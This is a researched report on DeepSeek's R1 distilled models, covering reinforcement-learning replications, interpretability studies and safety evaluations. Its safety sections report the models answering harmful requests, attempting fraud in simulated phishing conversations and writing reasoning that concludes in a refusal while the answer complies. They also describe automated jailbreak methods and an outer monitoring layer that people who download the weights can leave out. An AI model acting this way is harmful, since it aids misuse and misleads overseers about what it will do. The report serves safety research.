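| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.6 | 80.2 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.6 | 82.4 | 4.5 | 27.2 |

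All ten models improved on average, but the weaker ones made almost no progress on AIME. That may help explain why DeepSeek's early trials with 7B and 16B models failed, since it judged them mainly by AIME. DeepSeek also found that these models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer.

The difficulty of the problems had to suit the model, as GRPO's way of computing advantages would suggest. Zeng and colleagues also found that strict formatting rules held back models that were not yet good at following instructions. Longer answers were not always a good sign, since Mistral-7B's answers became incoherent text in a mixture of languages as they grew.

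### Matching DeepSeek at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had brought Qwen2.5-32B to 47.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 27.2 in SimpleRL-Zoo. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started from the same base model and reached only 30 with plain GRPO. The team then made five changes, one after another.

| Change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
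| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The changes were added cumulatively, so the gain from each one partly depends on the order. The largest gain came from replacing questions on which every advantage is zero. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt, so without replacements, less and less of each batch contributes to training.

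To let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, the DAPO team raised GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can increase in one update from the usual 20% to 28%. Under the 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The model therefore tends to keep choosing tokens that are already likely and stop exploring. DeepSeek set the limit to 10, or 1,000%, in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, and warns that a low limit can harm performance. The DAPO team suspected DeepSeek of leaving details out of its original paper, and this setting may be one of them.

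Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PPO instead of GRPO in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. Their reward checked only the final answer, and they dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They report beating DeepSeek's result on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO | Modified GRPO | PPO |
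| Problems | Mathematics, code, science | 17,000 in mathematics | 129,000 in mathematics and reasoning |
| Answers per update | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Updates | More than 10,000 | About half as many | 1,200 |
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 50 | Above 47.0 |

Hu and colleagues used nearly ten million answers in their full run, compared with a little over five million for DeepSeek. They emphasise that they needed only a tenth as many training steps, but each of their steps used sixteen times as many answers. DAPO's claim to have halved the number of steps is fairer because its steps were the same size as DeepSeek's, although the team also generated answers that it discarded.

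With only 30 problems on the test, scores of 50 and 47 are about the same. Both groups also focused on mathematics or closely related reasoning, while DeepSeek trained its model on code and science as well. Still, both groups showed that outsiders could reach DeepSeek's level at this model size, and others can rerun their work. The distilled 32B model still scored much higher than any of these models.

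### Why wrong answers grow longer

Longer answers were part of the appeal of R1-Zero, because they looked like a model learning to think for longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another cause in the GRPO formula. In its usual form, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|o_1|}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{|o_G|}\right),\qquad S_i=\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)$$

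where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $S_i$ adds up the contributions of those tokens, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its old probability, and $\varepsilon$ sets the limit on changes. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The problem lies in the division by $|o_i|$.

In the earlier example, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. Suppose the three wrong answers are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens long. Dividing by length gives each token of the shortest answer a penalty of 0.0058 and each token of the longest a penalty of 0.000058. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, short ones get more reinforcement per token.

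Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a different bias, towards questions that are very easy or very hard. If one answer in 16 is correct, the division raises its advantage from 0.94 to 3.87, whereas if eight are correct, it raises each correct answer's advantage only from 0.5 to 1.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". In the example, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25, regardless of answer length. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after the rewards had nearly stopped improving. Training it with Dr. GRPO gave similar accuracy, and its wrong answers were much shorter. They found the same division by length in five public PPO programs, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, so increasing answer length in those projects is weak evidence of better reasoning.

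The bias probably does not explain all of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers. It favours short correct answers, yet Liu and colleagues found that correct answers averaged 621 characters for V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's training had the bias, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length.

### What the base models could already do

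Liu and colleagues also looked for self-reflection in base models, before any reinforcement learning. They gave several models 500 competition mathematics questions and found self-reflection in nearly all of them, including V3-Base, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. One of V3-Base's answers contained "Aha!" and another "Wait, I'm overthinking". Self-reflection became more common in R1-Zero, but on nearly half of the questions they examined, R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

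Reinforcement learning still seems to have made self-reflection more frequent, except in the Qwen models that most replications used, which already showed it regularly. Liu and colleagues counted a question if even one of eight answers showed self-reflection, so their method detects rare cases. Zeng and colleagues measured the share of answers that showed it. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost none of the answers to about half, while in Qwen2.5-7B and 32B they were common from the start and barely changed.

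Qwen models were also better at mathematics than they first appeared. Developers usually wrap a question in a template, a fixed set of instructions about how to respond. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9 on five mathematics tests with DeepSeek's template and 33.1 with no template. Reinforcement learning brought it to about 40 either way, a gain of about 32 points from the lower starting score but only about 7 from the higher one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had trained these base models on questions joined to their answers, which would have made them close to chat models already.

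They used these findings to design a recipe that needs little compute. Dr. GRPO brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips. That score comes from a single attempt at each problem, so it could easily have been several points higher or lower. The average over the five tests is steadier. It was 51.4 for the trained model and 38.2 for the base model without a template.

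Llama-3.2-3B gained far less, from 3.3 to 6.8 on the same five tests. Reinforcement learning brought it to 14.8 after further training on mathematical text, and to 20.7 after training on questions joined to their solutions. This is good evidence that a model's earlier training limits how much reinforcement learning can improve it.

DeepSeek addressed the suspicion that base models had simply picked up reasoning from other AI systems by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1. After the training, it beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version by 22.3% to 7.9% on AIME 2024, and by 18.1% to 4.6% on the 2025 problems, which appeared after both models.

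That makes copying from o1 an unlikely explanation, but the model could still have learned to check its work from mathematics written by people or from the output of older chatbots. The two groups largely agree on this point. DeepSeek says that V3-Base's training text contained a great deal of reasoning, which allowed the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick from.

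### Improvement from meaningless rewards

A 2025 finding made the Qwen replications harder to interpret. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that Shao and colleagues found Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially even when its rewards were random or wrong. If a coin flip decides each reward, correct and incorrect answers have the same average advantage, zero, so the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. The improvement must therefore come from something else.

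One possible cause is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such leaks. It tests random rewards, rewards that favour wrong answers, and rewards for matching the model's own most common wrong answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines the model's internals and argues that training activates memorised answers. But it assumes part of that conclusion, because it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked.

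*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points instead to the limit on probability changes. The researchers trained on problems they believe Alibaba had not used for Qwen2.5-Math. They argue that with random rewards, the limit mainly affects how varied the model's answers are. A model that gives its most common answers even more often could score higher if those answers are usually right. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that learning to use an unfamiliar template could also raise scores.

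Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen with Llama in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. With eight training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained about 11. Llama reached its highest reward sooner, but largely by memorising the problems. It also did poorly when at least half of the training answers were wrong. The Llama base model learned much better after it was first trained to imitate written-out reasoning, and better still with extra mathematics training before that. A method's success on Qwen may therefore depend heavily on Qwen's earlier training, so the method needs testing on another model family.

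### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning clearly makes correct answers more frequent. It is harder to tell whether it lets a model solve problems that the base model never could. Researchers test this by allowing many attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate per attempt to 50% makes the model far more useful, but only raises the chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts from 92% to nearly 100%.

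*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. It reports that the base models could already produce the reasoning seen in the trained models, and that the range of problems a model could solve often shrank during training. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning from the teacher, which fits DeepSeek's finding that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for a 32B model.

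Zeng and colleagues found the opposite for Mistral-Small-24B. Even with up to 128 attempts per problem, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model on two competition tests. Their result may differ because Mistral almost never checked its work before training, so it had more room to improve. Neither result rules out the base model catching up with many more attempts, but a correct answer that turns up once in thousands of tries has little practical use.

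The choice of problems may matter too. GRPO cannot learn from a problem that the model never solves, so training on a fixed set of very hard problems gives the model little chance to exceed the base model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which typically moves from easier to harder problems, can take a model past that limit. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from models far smaller than R1-Zero. *Ring-Zero* (2026) has since applied the same approach to a model with a trillion parameters, about one and a half times as many as V3-Base.

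## What did researchers use the models for, and how safe did they prove to be?

Researchers used the distilled models mainly to study how language models reason, and were still publishing work on them in September 2026. The models answered many harmful requests, and the 70B model was less safe than the Llama model it started from on English-language tests. Two groups later reduced the problem by retraining the models on small sets of safety examples.

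### Downloads and hardware

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists 24.7 million Hugging Face downloads of the distilled 32B model by 23 May 2026, almost as many as R1's 24.8 million. The 32B ranked fourth among models of 10 to 50 billion parameters, ahead of Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B. The 70B had 4.6 million downloads and ranked ninth in its class. The other four distilled models are missing from the top-ten lists, but the 7B and 8B could still have had many downloads, since the tenth-placed model in the 7B to 9B class had 30.2 million.

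These figures count requests for a model's files, not users. Hugging Face includes requests from automated tests, while a company that copies a model to its own servers may be counted only once. Lambert and Brand also found that use of DeepSeek's models was concentrated in a few large ones and had not led to a broad range of derivatives. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Qwen models.

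Ollama's *deepseek-r1:7b* page shows 78.2 million downloads, but that count covers every size from 1.5B to the full R1. Ollama's "deepseek-r1:8b" is now the Qwen3 model that DeepSeek distilled from R1-0528, not the original Llama-8B. Anyone who uses that name to repeat an early 2025 experiment will be testing a different model.

Memory is the main hardware constraint. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the 32B model's weights take up about 64 gigabytes, and the example command in the model card for *DeepSeek-R1* splits them across two graphics chips. Compressing the weights to about 4 bits per parameter reduces this to roughly 16 gigabytes. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, lists a minimum of 8 gigabytes of memory for *deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-14b* and 19 for *deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-32b*. A student with a good laptop can therefore run most of these models, whereas R1 was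 too large for the 64-gigabyte machine Willison used.

### Why they suit research

Open weights let researchers record a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing each token), change them and see what happens to the output. With a closed model, outside researchers can do little more than send questions and read the replies. The distilled models also write out their whole chain of thought, so a researcher can cut it off after any sentence, substitute a different sentence and let the model continue. The starting models are public too, so researchers can compare a model before and after distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* offers the small models as a resource for understanding long chains of thought.

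### Where refusals begin

An ordinary chat model usually shows in its first few words whether it will refuse a request. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so the outcome could be settled before, during or after the chain. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) tested when this happens in the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

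They gave each model 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, the model wrote five chains of thought, and then five final answers to follow each chain. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full and specific help). Let $s_i$ be all 25 scores for request $i$, and $s_{ij}$ the five scores that follow chain $j$. The researchers compared the average of

$$\sigma(s_i)\quad\text{with the average of}\quad\sigma(s_{ij})$$

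where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a request has two chains, and the model always refuses after one and always complies after the other. The standard deviation is then 0.5 over all the answers but zero within each chain, so the chain accounts for all the variation.

Holding the chain fixed reduced the variation in all four models, so the text of the chain affects whether the model refuses. To find out where in the chain this happens, the researchers took 32 requests for which the choice of chain mattered most. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model write ten new continuations from each cut. The outcome was often settled after the first sentence in Llama-8B but developed more gradually in gpt-oss-20b.

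The researchers then forced Llama-8B to begin with particular sentences. For one request about identity theft, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. In Qwen-7B, the same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13. The two models' scores were not always this close, and another opening scored 0.18 in Llama-8B and 0.58 in Qwen-7B.

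Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models picked up these associations from their shared teacher, R1. That is plausible, but they did not run the test on R1 itself. They also selected requests on which the chain made a large difference, so its first sentence probably matters less for requests that a model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers.

### Looking inside the models

Other researchers looked for the internal causes of habits such as backtracking. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) identifies directions in the distilled models' activations that correspond to particular reasoning behaviours. If $h$ is the activation at some point in the model and $v$ is one of these directions, the researchers replace $h$ with

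$$h+\alpha v$$

where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Comparing the chains of thought with and without the change, they found that they could make a model backtrack more or express less uncertainty. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activations and the behaviour followed.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) compares models before and after distillation. It reports features for self-reflection and for checking calculations, as well as some directions that appear only in the distilled models. Researchers could use these to push a model towards overthinking or towards short, direct reasoning.

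*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) covers six models, including the distilled Llama-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The one for Llama-8B had 65,536 features and was trained partly on OpenThoughts-114k, one of the public data sets outside groups made from R1's answers.

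In August 2026, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* used the same tool on the distilled Qwen-7B, with and without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, a few features were strongly active however hard the problem was, while without one the activity was more spread out and varied with the problem. When the researchers suppressed the most active features, the model's mathematical formatting broke down every time, so these features do not seem to represent reasoning alone. In thinking mode, the model also wrote longer text with more remarks about its own reasoning but less useful content.

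### What the results say about other reasoning models

The distilled models learned to reason only by imitation, while R1 and gpt-oss-20b also went through reinforcement learning. A distilled model can therefore write "wait, let me check" because its training examples contained such phrases, whether or not the checking helps. Yamaguchi and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that findings on distilled models may not generalize. The difference they found between Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b is consistent with this but does not prove it, because gpt-oss-20b is also larger and had explicit safety training.

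Papers sometimes confuse distilled models with models trained by reinforcement learning (RL). In September 2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* repeated an experiment on the distilled Qwen-7B to see whether its findings extended to reasoning models, and wrongly described the model as "RL-trained". The researchers also altered numbered steps in the text after the chain of thought, not in the chain itself. Their set-up may have had other faults, since the model solved only 38.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the DeepSeek figure they cite for the same set is about 85%.

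Agreement between two distilled models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all six learned from the same examples. A claim about reasoning models in general needs at least one test on a model trained by reinforcement learning.

### Did distillation make the models less safe?

The 70B model is the only one in which a drop in safety can be clearly attributed to DeepSeek's fine-tuning. It started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already had safety training, while the other five started from base models with no comparable training.

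Zhou, Liu and colleagues made that comparison in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025). They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response was safe. On the first three tests in the table, a response generally counted as safe if nothing in it helped with the harmful request. In the phishing test, the tested model exchanged messages with another model playing the victim, and a conversation counted as safe only if the tested model never attempted the fraud.

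| Safe responses, % | AirBench (broad safety rules) | Cyberattack requests | Code-interpreter abuse | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 5,694 | 377 | 500 | 200 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 |
| Distilled Llama-70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

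The distilled model was less safe than Llama on all four tests, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The drops on AirBench and code-interpreter abuse are far too large to be chance. On cyberattack requests, the distilled model gave about 18 fewer safe responses out of 377, which could be chance. On phishing, Llama had behaved safely in only eight of 200 conversations, so the distilled model could not do much worse.

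The change also varied by subject. Llama was more than 20 points safer than the distilled model in some AirBench categories, including security risks, but 11 points less safe on hate and toxicity. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the distilled model gave full answers 94.8% of the time and Llama 96.8%, so the distilled model had not simply become more willing to answer everything.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, on AirBench questions that both models answered unsafely, two automatic graders rated the distilled model's answers as more helpful to the person asking. On most of the tests, the distilled model's chain of thought was less safe than its final answer, so an application that displays the chain can show harmful material even when the model ends by refusing.

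### The Chinese-language results

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six distilled models at China Unicom, a telecommunications company. One part of the test used multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, and the other had the models respond to risky questions. Each cell gives the instruction-tuned comparison model's score, then the distilled model's.

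| Distilled model | Risky content recognised, % | Refusals, % | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama-8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama-70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

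Only the last row of the table compares a model before and after distillation, although the researchers describe the whole table that way. In the other five rows, the comparison model is a separate product that Alibaba or Meta built from the same family. Those rows show how safe a distilled model is compared with the ordinary alternative, not how distillation changed its safety.

In the last row, the 70B model became worse at recognising risky content but refused slightly more often and gave half as many harmful answers. The percentages fit a test of 463 questions, in which case harmful answers would have fallen from 32 to 16. Refusals would have risen by only 12, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had been trained on little Chinese text and that DeepSeek's examples improved its understanding of the questions. If so, distillation could have made the model behave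 better in Chinese but worse on the English tests that Zhou and colleagues used.

One result was consistent. All six distilled models scored lower than their comparison models at recognising discrimination, by 2 to 25 points.

### The likely cause

DeepSeek gave R1 safety training that the distilled models did not get. It trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts, with responses labelled safe or unsafe, to score safety during R1's final round of reinforcement learning. The distilled models had only supervised fine-tuning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for them. If their reasoning examples came from a checkpoint before that final round, as one of DeepSeek's appendices says, the distilled models were not trained on output from the safety-trained version of R1.

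Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning undid some of Llama's safety training. Earlier research had found that supervised fine-tuning can do this. But the five distilled models built on base models still refused about 60% of the risky Chinese questions, so they had probably learned to refuse from DeepSeek's general examples or from text in their original training.

### Repairing the models

Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom fine-tuned R1 and its six distilled models on about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and ordinary reasoning. Across the distilled models, average recognition of risky content rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, refusals rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Reasoning declined slightly, with coding scores falling by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The paper reports an 18.39-point rise in refusals across all seven models, but its table shows a rise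 of 8.39 points, from 60.54% to 68.93%. The training examples covered some of the same subjects as the test, including discrimination, so the safety gains may be smaller on other subjects.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), at Tsinghua University and Huawei, used far less data. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, they fine-tuned three of the distilled models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, plus 100 harmless questions to discourage needless refusals. They then tested the models on 50 other harmful requests, as written and with each of two automated methods of getting around refusals. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe responses, averaged over the three conditions.

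| Safety examples used | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| R1's usual responses, filtered for safety | 38.0% | 36.0% | 31.3% |
| R1 instructed to consider safety | 14.7% | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| R1 instructed to refuse at once and not reconsider | 6.7% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Short reasoning by GPT-4o | 7.3% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Fixed refusal with no reasoning | 63.3% | 34.7% | 26.7% |

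R1's usual responses helped only modestly, even after a safety classifier had removed the unsafe ones. The team found five risky patterns in the reasoning:

- It never recognises that the request is harmful.
- It recognises the harm but wavers over whether to help.
- It rejects the harmful request but wavers over the harmless-looking story around it.
- It adds dangerous details while explaining the risk.
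- It concludes that the model should refuse, but the answer complies.

The classifier removed many examples of the other patterns but mostly missed the wavering over the surrounding story, and that pattern's share of the data rose from 33% to 66%. In a smaller trial on Qwen-7B, removing the other four patterns did not help, but removing all five cut unsafe responses from 45% to 21%. Discarding every risky trace would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the team changed R1's instructions to make it write better examples from the start.

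Safety did not require long reasoning, since GPT-4o's short reasoning worked about as well as R1's. Some reasoning did seem to matter, because training on a fixed refusal without any reasoning left Qwen-7B as unsafe as before and cut Qwen-32B's MATH-500 score from 92.2 to 52.2. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding about first sentences, since a short chain of reasoning that begins by identifying the risk may be enough to determine the outcome.

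Safety training on the best R1 examples had modest drawbacks. The three models wrongly refused 5% to 7% of harmless questions, up from 1% to 3%. Average reasoning scores barely changed for the two Qwen models but fell from 47.2 to 41.9 for Llama-8B. The Llama-8B result is doubtful because the team measured only 63.8 on MATH-500 before any safety training, while DeepSeek and Hugging Face both measured about 89.

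### DeepSeek's advice to people who run the models

DeepSeek says developers who offer open models to the public should add their own risk controls. Its own service checks conversations against a list of keywords and sends any matches to V3, which reviews them against written safety rules. The service can then withdraw the answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports safety tests with and without this outer layer of risk controls. When DeepSeek combined its test questions with known methods of getting around safeguards, R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time without the controls and 4.3% with them, though the system with controls rejected 87.3% of the requests. DeepSeek published no such figures for the distilled models, and people who download them don't get these controls.

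The advice is sensible for a company running a public service, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it can leave out the controls. DeepSeek also acknowledges that further fine-tuning can remove a public model's built-in protections. The same limit applies to the repaired versions.

### Where the models stand in late 2026

Newer open-weight models quickly overtook the distilled ones. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, three months after R1. In the Tsinghua group's tests, Qwen3-14B scored 80.8 on AIME 2024 and 63.9 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 71.7 and 56.6 for the distilled 32B, a model more than twice its size. Qwen3-14B was also much safer when given harmful requests as written, responding unsafely to 4% of them, compared with 36% for the 32B. It was less safe under the two automated attacks, with unsafe response rates of 84% and 92%, compared with 56% and 64% for the 32B.

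Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and *Trace as State* (2026) notes that DeepSeek released two versions of its V4 Pro model, in April and August 2026. The distilled models are now obsolete for practical work. Researchers still have reason to use them because they are small, their starting models are public, and new results can be compared with nearly two years of earlier work.
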